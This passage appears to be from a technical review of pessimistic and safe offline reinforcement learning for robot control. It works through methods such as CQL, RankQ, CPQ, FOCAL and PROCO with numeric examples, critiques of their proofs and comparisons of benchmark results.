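| Action | Five critics' estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one deviation |
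|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 50, 51, 49, 50, 50 | 50 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| Unseen | 70, 40, 65, 45, 60 | 56 | 11.6 | 44.4 |

A policy that ranks actions by the mean picks the unseen action, but one that first subtracts a standard deviation picks the recorded action. The choice changes when the penalty weight k, the number of standard deviations subtracted, is 0.55. At k = 0.5, the unseen action still scores higher, at 50.2 against 49.7, so the engineer's choice of k can decide what the robot does.

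Suppose instead that all five critics extrapolate the same upward trend and rate the unseen action 70, 71, 69, 70 and 70, when its true value is 0. The penalty is only 0.6, and the unseen action wins with a score of 69.4. Adding more critics of the same kind would not help, because the error is in the mean and the penalty measures only the spread. If the critics bootstrap from a shared target, one inflated target can raise all their estimates together.

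Kumar and colleagues found signs of this in 2020 by comparing each method's estimate of its policy's value with the policy's actual return. The ensembles used the lowest estimate among their members, which is another common form of pessimism.

| Hopper data | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,000 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | +15 million | +2,500 | +1,400 |
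| Medium | −7 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 |

The lowest of 20 estimates can be too high only if all 20 are too high. Increasing the ensemble from 2 to 20 critics greatly reduced the errors, but they were still far too large for the estimates to be usable. Later ensemble methods became competitive, but they needed the large amount of computation mentioned earlier.

### Penalising a learned model

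A third approach learns a model of how the world responds to actions, trains the policy on simulated experience from that model, and lowers the reward where the model is uncertain. MOPO, a 2020 method, works this way:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The function u estimates the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty is part of the reward, bootstrapping also lowers the values of earlier actions that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, if an approach leads in three steps to a situation with a penalty of 0.5, its value falls by 0.99³ × 0.5, or about 0.49, even if the approach is familiar. MOReL, another method from 2020, rules out poorly covered state-action pairs instead of applying a graded penalty.

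These methods depend on u just as critic ensembles depend on their spread. If u measures disagreement among several models, and they all wrongly predict that the cup stays upright at 1 m/s, the penalty is small and the policy trains on false successes.

### When pessimism provably works

Reducing estimates by their uncertainty has a strong theoretical justification, which *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates with a choice made only once. Suppose each recorded reward is the action's true mean plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. One good action has a mean of 1 and 100 recordings, while 20 poor actions have a mean of 0 and one recording each. The good action's average will be close to 1, but the highest of the 20 single recordings will be about 1.9 on average, and choosing the action with the largest average will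 select a poor one about 97% of the time.

Jin and colleagues call this a *spurious correlation*, because the same data produce both the error and the choice. The solution is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of recordings, n, grows. With a penalty of 3/√n, the good action scores about 0.7, and a poor action can win only if its single recording exceeds 3.7. The chance of a wrong choice drops to about 0.2%.

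Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, applies this at every step of a longer task. It works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) from each estimated target. The theory requires that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the true error in that target for every state-action pair at once. The argument then takes three steps:

1. An estimate that is off by at most Γ cannot exceed the truth once Γ is subtracted, so the chosen policy does at least as well as its penalised estimate.
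2. The penalised estimate for the best policy falls short of the truth by at most 2Γ at each step.
3. The algorithm chose its policy for having the highest penalised estimate, so the shortfall in step 2 also limits how much worse it can be than the best policy.

For a task of H steps, this gives

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

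The sum covers only the states and actions that the best policy π* would visit. Missing data at 1 m/s add nothing to the sum if the best policy never moves that fast. If Γ is 0.01 at each of 20 steps along the best path, the learned policy loses at most 0.4. But if the data miss one necessary action and its Γ is 1, the bound is at least 2, which is useless for a task with a maximum return of 1. The theorem holds even if the data do not cover a good policy, but its guarantee is useful only if they do. When they do, and the task fits a linear model, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories.

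Jin and colleagues also proved that, in the linear case, no algorithm can do better by more than a factor that depends on the length of the task and the number of features. The size of Γ still matters in practice. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based only on counts as overly pessimistic and also uses the variance of outcomes. Ignoring constants, in a 20-step task with up to 1 point per step, a count-based penalty after 100 recordings is about 2, while a variance-based penalty is about 0.3 if the outcome has a standard deviation of 3 points.

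With neural networks, Γ rarely bounds the true error as required. In the linear case, engineers know the features in advance, so they can calculate how well the data determine the prediction for any action. A deep network learns its features from the data, and its output for actions outside the data depends on its architecture and starting weights. In the example where all five critics were wrong, Γ would have to be at least 70, but the ensemble's spread was only 0.6. Recording more slow reaches would not reveal the problem.

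An engineer could satisfy the condition by giving every unrecorded action the largest possible penalty, but that requires a reliable way to recognise unrecorded actions. An imperfect penalty lacks the theorem's guarantee, but it can still improve a policy because it only has to rank bad actions below good ones.

### Too much pessimism

*RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) makes two objections to CQL for robots that first learn offline and then continue with real trials. The first is that CQL's pessimism has no limit. With enough offline training, estimates for unfamiliar actions can fall so far that they distort the critic's slope, which many methods follow to improve the policy. Between 0.2 and 0.3 m/s, the true value of a reach rises by 0.8 per m/s. If the critic's estimate drops from 0.82 at 0.3 m/s to −100 at 0.4 m/s, the slope there is about −1,000 per m/s, and a single update could move the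 policy much too far. If the robot later tries 0.4 m/s and succeeds, the critic needs many updates to correct its estimate.

In a small test with two-dimensional actions, CQL's values and slopes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods. Choi and Xu also saw sharp spikes in the slopes when they trained a robot policy with CQL. The spikes subsided before offline training ended, so they are a sign of possible instability, not a proven cause of failure.

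*Cal-QL* (2023) answers this objection with a floor. It replaces Q(s,a) in CQL's downward term with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, a different use of μ from CQL's. If the operators' own behaviour is worth 0.74 from some state, the downward push stops once an unfamiliar action's estimate reaches 0.74.

Choi and Xu's second objection applies to Cal-QL too. Both methods raise the estimates for all recorded actions, including those that led to failure. If most recordings are failures, the critic can steer the policy towards the actions that failed.

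RankQ replaces the uniform preference for recorded actions with a ranking. For each action from a successful recording, it ranks the original above a slightly noisy copy, that copy above one with twice the noise, and the noisier copy above a random action. It also ranks the successful action above an action taken from an unrelated state. Actions from failed recordings only have to rank above random ones. Each comparison between a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻ adds this loss:

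$$\log\big(1+e^{\,Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)}\big)$$

The push to correct the estimates is 95% of its maximum when they are in the wrong order by 3 points, and 5% when they are in the right order by 3 points. CQL's push stays equally strong however low the estimate falls.

The ranking assumes that actions closer to a successful one are usually better. In the earlier box example, the operators steer left at −0.2 m/s or right at 0.2 m/s. Adding noise of 0.2 m/s to the left detour sends the robot straight ahead into the box, while adding 0.4 m/s gives the right detour. When RankQ compares these two noisy actions, it ranks driving into the box above a safe route. Recordings of the right detour would counteract this ranking, but Choi and Xu acknowledge that tasks with several distinct solutions can violate the assumption.

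### How well does ranking work?

Choi and Xu tested RankQ on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, they collected 200 attempts by the model at each task for offline training, then allowed 800 online trials. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Task and stage | Starting model | CQL | Cal-QL | RankQ |
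|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate, after offline training | 74% | 74% | 33% | 90% |
| Carrot onto plate, after online trials | 74% | 81% | 74% | 93% |
| Cube stacking, after offline training | 24% | 8% | 9% | 71% |
| Cube stacking, after online trials | 24% | 26% | 30% | 94% |
| Spoon into bowl, after offline training | 21% | 17% | 5% | 48% |
| Spoon into bowl, after online trials | 21% | 26% | 21% | 80% |

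About 80% of the recordings for the last two tasks were failures, which is consistent with the second objection to CQL. A version of CQL that also used information about which recordings succeeded stayed near the starting success rate on cube stacking, so that information alone does not explain RankQ's gains. Removing the comparison with actions from unrelated states made RankQ's performance collapse.

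The offline advantage did not appear on every task. With 800 recordings of a more varied cube-stacking task, the success rate was 8% before offline training and 4% with RankQ, 6% with CQL and 11% with Cal-QL after it. RankQ took the lead only during the online trials, finishing at 88% against 74% for Cal-QL. On the simulated hand's pen task, RankQ succeeded 5% of the time after offline training and Cal-QL 75%. Choi and Xu could not reproduce the published Cal-QL results on D4RL with the released code, so the size of RankQ's lead there is uncertain.

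After transfer to a physical arm, the cube-stacking policies each ran 72 trials. The starting model succeeded in 43.1%, Cal-QL in 84.7%, and RankQ in 88.9%. The difference between the last two is three trials, which chance could easily produce. The 88.9% comes from a checkpoint 40% of the way through online training, chosen because the final policy had learned to drop the cube from a height. The final policy matched Cal-QL at 84.7%. RankQ's successful attempts were somewhat faster, at 13.0 seconds for the checkpoint and 12.3 for the final policy, against 14.8 for Cal-QL. All of these policies had extensive online practice in simulation, so the trials do not test offline pessimism alone.

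Training the critic on targets that follow the recorded trajectory for several steps reduces the need for pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines such targets with CQL's penalty. The critic then learns the value of a mixture of the behaviour policy, with weight λ, and the new policy, with weight 1 − λ. In the earlier one-state machine, the unseen action's excess of 5 points raised the recorded action's estimate by 495. With λ = 0.7, the same excess would raise it by 148.5, even before any penalty. Kim and Oh report better D4RL results than methods with one-step targets and less sensitivity to α than CQL. However, a large λ makes the critic's estimates depend more on the operators' habits, including their mistakes.

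### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can improve a policy even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in Hopper recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, then trained policies with ATAC, a pessimistic offline method. Many of these policies hopped significantly better than the behaviour policy and a cloned policy, and some outdid policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this. The same effect appeared with several other methods, including CQL and IQL, on dozens of simulated datasets.

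Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a *survival instinct*. A pessimistic method penalises actions that lead outside the data, even several steps later. In effect, it maximises whatever rewards it receives while staying within the support of the data. If nearly every way of staying there is also a good way to do the task, the rewards hardly matter.

A small grid world shows that this result can come from how the data is recorded. A program searches for a key and must avoid lava. Recordings stop early when the program touches the lava, but it can stay at the key forever. Pessimistic value iteration assigns the lowest value to trajectories that end early, so it learned to reach the key with all three kinds of false reward. Behaviour cloning failed because it copied recorded actions regardless of where they led.

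In the cup task, the operators might stop recording whenever the cup falls. If each stop is treated as missing data, a pessimistic critic will lower the value of approaches that lead to a fall, even without cost labels. But if the recordings continue after the fall, a toppled cup becomes a familiar state, and pessimism no longer lowers the value of reaching it.

The proof therefore needs three main conditions. The method must be pessimistic enough, the data must cover what the best policy would do, and the data must have a *positive bias*, meaning that policies that stay within the data also do well on the real task. The policy is less likely to leave the data when the method is more pessimistic and the dataset is larger, so the guarantee is weaker for a small robot dataset. "Safe" here means staying in recorded situations, which protects the robot only if those situations are themselves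 safe.

These results also complicate the earlier evidence for varied data. Li and colleagues found that broader coverage can raise the best achievable performance when rewards are correct, but can also make the policy more sensitive to incorrect ones. They recommend retraining each method with false rewards as a control, because a good Hopper score may come from the recorded trajectories ending when the robot falls.

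The bias can also prevent the robot from learning the behaviour the user wants, even when the rewards are correct. If the operators stopped recording after each successful grasp but the dataset marked those stops as missing data, a pessimistic critic could learn to avoid grasping the cup.

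## What changes when the critic must also predict danger?

A policy that maximises reward drifts towards actions whose reward the critic overestimates. If the policy must also keep its cost below a limit, it also drifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Cost critics learn from Bellman targets as reward critics do, with the cost c in place of the reward r, so their errors on unrecorded actions can also spread to recorded ones.

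### How a small underestimate passes the limit

Suppose the recorded action in the earlier one-state machine costs 1 per step instead of earning 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true cost is 100. The critic always rates an unrecorded action 0.5 cheaper, and the policy, which has to stay under a limit of 60, picks that action for the next step. Training then settles where

$$Q_c = 1 + 0.99\,(Q_c-0.5)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_c=\frac{0.505}{0.01}=50.5$$

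The recorded action now appears to satisfy the limit, although its true cost is 100 and every cost in the dataset is correct.

The absolute size of the estimate matters more for cost than for reward. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2025) explains that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Adding 20 to every reward estimate, for example, doesn't change which action the policy chooses. Subtracting 20 from every cost estimate also preserves the ranking, but an action with a true cost of 75 is then estimated at 55 and passes a limit of 60.

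Many safe learning methods maximise Q_r − λQ_c, where Q_r is the reward critic, Q_c is the cost critic and λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. In the example, the estimate of 50.5 is below the limit of 60, so λ falls towards zero and the policy is eventually trained to maximise reward alone.

TD3 uses the lower of two estimates to avoid overestimating rewards. This is a common protection, but applying it to costs also makes the critic underestimate danger. If two cost critics are each unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5, the lower estimate is 2.8 too low on average. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the lower of two estimates in its cost targets. Its method adds up several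 steps of recorded costs before using an estimate, which reduces the bias but doesn't reverse it.

### When the limit and the data conflict

The obvious way to learn safely offline is to limit both the policy's cost and its divergence from the data. Xu and colleagues point out that if the recordings mix safe and unsafe behaviour, there may be no policy that satisfies both limits.

Suppose the operators have two habits, each used half the time. One has an expected cost of 10 and the other 50, so a policy that copies them averages 30. To meet a limit of 20, the policy must use the safer habit at least 75% of the time, which gives it a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 0.13 from the operators' policy. If the engineer allows a divergence of at most 0.1, the lowest achievable expected cost is about 21, so no policy can meet both limits.

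Deleting the unsafe recordings removes the conflict but also discards information about how to earn high rewards. A risky run may include many safe steps that a better policy could combine with steps from cautious runs. Loosening the divergence limit keeps those steps available but allows more actions whose cost the critic has to extrapolate from the data.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous

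CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning), the 2021 method whose detector scores a CVAE's code, has no divergence limit. Instead, it raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions until they fail the cost limit. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Raise the cost of unfamiliar actions.** The program samples several actions from the current policy in each recorded state and keeps those that the detector flags. If ν is the distribution of flagged actions and y_c is the usual cost target, the cost critic minimises

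$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

2. **Filter the reward targets.** The reward critic's target counts the next action's value only if its predicted cost is within the limit κ:

$$y_r=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa)\,Q_r(s',a')\big]$$

3. **Update the policy.** The policy maximises the average of 𝟙(Q_c(s,a) ≤ κ) Q_r(s,a), so an action that fails the check is worth nothing, whatever its predicted reward.

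Training increases α until the flagged actions have an average predicted cost of 1.5κ. In the cup task, with κ = 0.1, this brings the predicted cost of 1 m/s to about 0.15. If the reward critic overrates that speed at 1.4, the filter replaces the 1.4 with 0, so the overestimate doesn't raise the estimated values of the recorded actions.

Step 1 resembles CQL with the sign reversed, but it applies only to flagged actions. Xu and colleagues argue that raising the estimated cost of every action the policy proposes would make the estimates for familiar actions less accurate. In preliminary experiments, they also found that Q_r − λQ_c worked badly with the altered cost critic, so CPQ uses that critic only to accept or reject actions.

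Replacing a rejected value with 0 is pessimistic only because CPQ assumes that rewards are never negative. If each step before the grasp instead has a reward of −1, a 20-step reach is worth −18.2, and a rejected action, at 0, has a higher value than any successful reach. Adding a constant to every reward would remove the negative numbers, but it would also reward the robot for taking longer.

The filter has another weakness in states that are already dangerous. If every action sampled from the policy fails the check, they all score 0, and the policy gets no information about which one is least harmful.

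### Does the penalty theorem hold?

Xu and colleagues give a theorem for the size of α that lifts every unfamiliar action above the limit. They count an action as unfamiliar if π_β(a|s)/ν(a|s) ≤ ε. For a critic that is a table with one entry per state-action pair, training settles at

$$\hat Q_c = Q_c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\left[\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}\right]$$

Here Q_c is the true cost, I is the identity matrix, and P contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under the policy.

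The formula divides by π_β, so it applies only to actions with a non-zero behaviour probability. This excludes 1 m/s, which no operator ever chose. The proof behind CQL has the same limitation.

The proof also contains an error. It derives the required α by multiplying the shortfall κ − Q_c by I − γP, and describes that matrix as having no negative entries. Two state-action pairs that lead to each other are a counterexample:

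$$I-\gamma P=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.99\\-0.99&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-\gamma P)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}50.25&49.75\\49.75&50.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse is the matrix with no negative entries, because it equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, a sum of non-negative terms. This gives a simpler result. The first term of the sum is I, so the penalty on an action is at least (α/2)(ν/π_β). For an unfamiliar action, ν/π_β is at least 1/ε, so the penalty is at least α/(2ε). Every unfamiliar action therefore reaches the limit if

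$$\alpha\;\ge\;2\varepsilon\,\max_{s,a}\big(\kappa-Q_c(s,a)\big)$$

with α = 0 if no action is below the limit. In words, α must be at least twice ε times the largest shortfall.

The difference can be large. Suppose every action has a true cost of 10, the limit is 30 and ε is 0.1. If the published condition means an ordinary matrix product, it requires only α = 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.04. For an action with ν/π_β = 10 that leads back to familiar actions, this raises the predicted cost from 10 to 10.2. The corrected condition requires α = 4, which raises the predicted cost to 30, the limit.

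The penalty also spreads to earlier actions. If the policy follows a familiar action with that unfamiliar one, the familiar action's predicted cost rises by 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. This discourages the policy from approaching situations where it would do something untested, but it also changes the predicted costs of familiar actions, which Xu and colleagues intended CPQ to leave unchanged.

Their second theorem guarantees that the policy's cost ends up within the limit and that its reward is close to the best achievable. This cost is the critic's estimate, so the actual cost can exceed the limit if the critic underestimates it. The reward guarantee is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a squared fitting error of one in a million, the bound on lost reward is at least 398, although no return can exceed 100 if each step earns at most 1.

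### What the original experiments tested

Xu and colleagues used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and defined the cost as the torque applied at the joints, aiming to make the motors last longer. The limit on discounted cost was 30. Each dataset had two million samples, half from a policy trained to respect the limit and half from one trained only for reward.

In the learning curves, CPQ earned more reward than versions of BCQ and BEAR with Lagrange multipliers while staying within the cost limit. BEAR's two multipliers, one for cost and one for divergence, rose in turn and outweighed the reward. A fourth method, which had no protection against unfamiliar actions, diverged on all three robots.

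CPQ's cost sometimes fell well below the limit because the detector flagged familiar actions as out-of-distribution and training inflated their estimated cost. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a better detector would improve the results. The same mistake on a physical robot would make it avoid ordinary movements.

Torque is also an easy danger to predict. It depends directly on the command, so a large unfamiliar action has a higher cost, and an engineer could calculate its immediate cost without a critic. But the cost of knocking over a cup depends on what happens next, and the recordings don't show that for an unfamiliar action.

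### How CPQ fared on a common benchmark

These experiments are old, but researchers still use CPQ as a baseline. Most comparisons use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a 2023 benchmark of simulated navigation, running and driving tasks. DSRL rescales reward so that 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest. It also divides the average cost per episode by the cost limit, and a policy counts as safe if the result is at most 1.

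*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested CPQ on 26 tasks, and CPQ met the limit on only 12. On all 12, its reward score was zero or below, about as bad as the worst recorded episode or worse. Nine of the 12 were driving tasks, where a car that hardly moves would probably score about the same.

Hu and colleagues report a better result, with CPQ staying within the cost limit on 27 of 38 tasks. Their results conflict with those of Keswani and colleagues even where the limit was the same. The table compares results from these two papers and from Guo and colleagues on four tasks where a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each cell gives CPQ's reward, then its cost. All three papers set the cost limit at 10.

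| Robot | Guo and colleagues | Keswani and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01, cost 0.00 | −1.01, cost 0.00 | −1.01, cost 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71, cost 14.7 | 0.08, cost 2.56 | 0.08, cost 2.56 |
| Hopper | 0.57, cost 0.00 | 0.25, cost 15.02 | 0.57, cost 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 0.08, cost 0.96 | 0.06, cost 4.10 | 0.31, cost 0.65 |

Depending on who ran it, CPQ either never broke the speed limit on Hopper or exceeded its cost limit fifteenfold. Different settings may explain part of this gap, since Hu and colleagues tried several configurations and reported the one with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Choosing a configuration that way on a physical robot would mean running the unsafe ones too. On five tasks, the CPQ scores from Hu and colleagues match those from Keswani and colleagues to two decimal places, so the two sets of results may not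 be independent.

All three papers propose methods that compete with CPQ, so there was little incentive to tune CPQ carefully. But CPQ is unreliable whichever paper's numbers are used. On Ant, where the three papers agree, its reward is far below that of the worst recording.

Hu and colleagues' own method stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks. In their method, a Transformer network proposes candidate actions based on the recent history and targets for the remaining reward and cost, and critics choose among them. The choice of configuration also affects these scores. Several costs lie between 0.98 and 0.99, and picking the best-rewarded configuration that passes a noisy test favours those that passed by luck.

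### Adding a margin for uncertainty

An ensemble of reward critics can be made pessimistic by subtracting the spread of its estimates. For cost, the spread has to be added. Guo and colleagues use this *upper confidence bound*:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation}$$

Suppose five critics predict costs of 22, 24, 27, 30 and 32. Their mean of 27 is below a limit of 30, but adding one standard deviation (k = 1) gives a bound of 30.7, which exceeds it. As with rewards, the margin doesn't help if all five critics make the same mistake.

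DRCORL averages this bound over starting states to decide what to train next. If the result is well below the limit, it trains the policy for higher reward. If the result is well above the limit, it trains the policy for lower cost. In between, it compares the direction that improves reward with the direction that improves cost. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and averages what remains. For example, if reward improves along (1, 0) and cost along (−2, 1), a plain average of (−0.5, 0.5) would lower the reward. The adjusted average, (0.1, 0.7), improves both according to the critics.

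DRCORL also trains its cost critic to give higher estimates for all of the policy's actions, familiar or not, which Xu and colleagues had advised against. It still stayed within the cost limit on all four running tasks, with rewards of 0.68 to 0.88. A diffusion model of the recorded behaviour keeps the policy close to the data, so the experiments don't show how much the confidence bound contributes.

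Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy's cost can exceed the behaviour policy's. They interpret it as a guarantee that the learned policy is at least as safe, but the bound allows a large increase in cost. The allowed increase grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a divergence of 0.01 and the bound's other error term set to zero, the bound allows an increase of 1,414, which is more than the highest possible discounted cost of 100.

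### Limits that must hold at every step

The limits so far apply to an average, so they allow occasional accidents. A limit that applies at every step forbids any violation, which means the robot must also avoid situations that are still safe but make a later violation unavoidable.

Suppose the gripper is 5 cm from the cup and moving towards it at 0.3 m/s, and the arm can slow down by at most 0.6 m/s each second. The gripper needs 0.3²/(2 × 0.6) = 0.075 m, or 7.5 cm, to stop. The collision is therefore already unavoidable, even though the cup is still upright and the immediate cost is 0. A state is *feasible* if some policy can satisfy the limit at every step from then on, so this state is infeasible.

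*Reachability analysis* finds the feasible states by tracking the worst future moment instead of the total cost. Keswani and colleagues set a hazard h to −1 in a state without cost and 25 in a state with cost. The hazard critic learns towards

$$y_h=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big(h(s),V_h(s')\big)$$

where V_h(s′) is the hazard of the next state if the robot acts as safely as it can. A positive value means that the state is infeasible. One step before an unavoidable collision, the target is 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.7, and two steps before, it is 24.5. The warning fades slowly, but it does fade. With γ = 0.99, the target drops below zero about 325 steps before the collision, or 32 seconds at ten steps per second, and the state then counts as feasible.

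Finding the safest next action means searching for the lowest predicted hazard, which again favours underestimates. The solution is to reverse IQL's expectile so that it favours low values. With τ = 0.9 and equal numbers of recorded hazards of 0 and 10, the reversed expectile is 1, while the original is 9. The critic can thus approximate the hazard of the safest recorded action without evaluating unrecorded ones. FISOR, a 2024 method that uses a diffusion policy, already trained its hazard critic this way.

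*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looks ahead in another way, by labeling each recorded state-action pair with the worst discounted cost over the next several steps. If the cup falls three steps later, the label is 0.99³, or 0.97, even though the immediate cost is 0. A CVAE then generates new state-action pairs, and a classifier trained with these labels identifies the unsafe and unfamiliar ones. Training raises the predicted cost of those pairs and lowers their predicted reward.

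This label depends on what the operators did next. If they could have stopped in time but didn't, the label is as high as if the collision had been unavoidable, which errs on the side of caution. The label can also be too low, because an operator may have escaped by skill or luck from a situation that the learned policy would handle badly.

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, uses the hazard critic to decide what the policy should learn from each recording. It trains a CVAE to reproduce the recorded actions, with an added push towards higher predicted reward in feasible states and lower predicted hazard in infeasible ones. This guides the policy in states where CPQ's filter would return only zeros.

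FISOR instead imitates recorded actions with exponential weights, much like IQL, and these weights magnify the critics' errors. With IQL's β = 3, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/3 make the average weight 1.65 times too large. Doubling the errors makes it 7.4 times too large. Implementations cap the weights, which prevents extreme values but also gives the best actions the same weight even when some are better than others.

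FOCAL also changes how it samples actions as danger approaches. Far from any hazard, it draws the CVAE's code z from a standard Gaussian. As the predicted hazard rises towards zero, it narrows that distribution to favour more typical actions. It then discards candidates with a positive predicted hazard, or takes the least hazardous one if all are positive. However, a code near zero can still decode to an atypical action. In the box example, if −1 stands for the left detour and 1 for the right, codes near 0 may decode to straight ahead, and FOCAL would then depend on the hazard critic to flag that action.

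In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, FOCAL and FISOR were the only methods to meet the limit on all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned more reward on average than FISOR in navigation and running, and about the same in driving. On Walker2d, FOCAL took 1.4 milliseconds per step, including the simulation, and FISOR took 18. Both times would fit within the arm's 100 milliseconds.

However, these scores measure average cost, as Keswani and colleagues state, so they don't show that either method satisfies a limit at every step. An average within the limit can also include a policy that exceeds it. On one navigation task, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. Because costs can't be negative, one of the three policies must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit.

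### Learning about danger from safe recordings

A cost critic needs examples of danger, but careful operators provide few or none. If every recorded cost is 0, the critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere, and every action then satisfies the cost limit. A detector could still flag a speed of 1 m/s as unfamiliar, but it would not flag an ordinary approach that became dangerous only because nobody stopped it.

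Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. When a robot is about to hit an obstacle, someone usually intervenes and ends the recording. The last state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Existing methods treat that state as no more dangerous than any other.

Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from a written description of the danger:

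1. A large language model turns the description into a program that computes cost, deliberately drawing the boundary too wide. For the cup, it might count any gripper position within 3 cm as a collision.
2. The method tests this program on up to 100 unsafe examples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe recordings, of which it should flag only a limited share. If it fails, the language model tries again.
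3. Several learned models of the robot's movement simulate short continuations from recorded states, with noise added to the actions. PROCO keeps the continuations that end in a violation.
4. The hazard critic trains on both the recordings and the simulated violations, using the most dangerous next state that any of the models predicts.

The wide boundary in step 1 makes the simulation in step 3 easier because the models need to predict only a few steps before reaching a "violation", so their errors have less time to build up. But the theoretical guarantee that PROCO recognises every infeasible state assumes that one of the models is exactly right, which is hard to justify for movements missing from the data.

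Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 navigation and running tasks and added PROCO to three existing methods. A task counts as safe if the normalised cost is at most 1.

| Method | Safe tasks | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 of 17 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 of 17 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
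| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Behaviour cloning, which ignores cost, had an average cost of 4.44, lower than any of the three safety methods without PROCO. But it wasn't safe on any task either, even though every action it copied came from safe data. Small copying errors can carry a robot into states that the operators never visited. FISOR had met the limit on all 26 tasks in the tests by Keswani and colleagues and on 33 of 38 in those by Hu and colleagues when its data included violations, but it failed on all 17 tasks when its data had none.

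PROCO's improvement is large, but it sacrifices most of the reward and falls short of the paper's stated goal of no violations. The scores divide cost by 10, so FISOR with PROCO still incurred an average cost of 6 per episode. The tests also used some unsafe data, since the 100 examples for checking the cost program came from real violations. An engineer with a physical arm might have to stage or simulate such violations.

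Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) go further in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* by giving the program neither cost labels nor a description of the danger. A classifier estimates whether each state resembles the demonstrated ones. In states that don't, a penalty replaces the reward, and training caps the estimated value at that of the nearest demonstrated state.

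The method applies this judgement to each step because judging a whole trajectory at once is too strict. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being safe and the chances multiply, the trajectory scores only 36%. A step-by-step score can also favour actions that lead back to familiar states after a mistake. But the method learns partly from new trials, so a physical robot would have to visit doubtful states during training.

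## When is an unfamiliar action worth taking?

Most of the methods described so far avoid or penalise actions that are missing from the data. This protects the critic, but it also excludes some good actions and, in a few situations, the only safe one.

### What a blanket penalty costs

One reason to go beyond the data is that the data may be poor. If every operator was timid, a robot that only combines recorded speeds can't reach faster than the fastest of them. DOSER, the 2026 method with the diffusion detector, treats some unfamiliar actions as promising. On Hopper recordings from a random policy, Wang and colleagues report scores of 31.2 for DOSER, 7.9 for CQL and 4.1 for behaviour cloning. But on random Walker2d recordings, DOSER scored 3.5, below the 12.8 they list for BEAR.

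An unseen action can also be predictable because it lies between recorded ones. The earlier straight-line estimate for 0.25 m/s was accurate for this reason, and a penalty on unseen actions would discard it. Such estimates work only if the outcome changes smoothly from one recorded action to the other. In the box example, driving straight ahead also lies between two recorded actions, but the outcome does not change smoothly between them.

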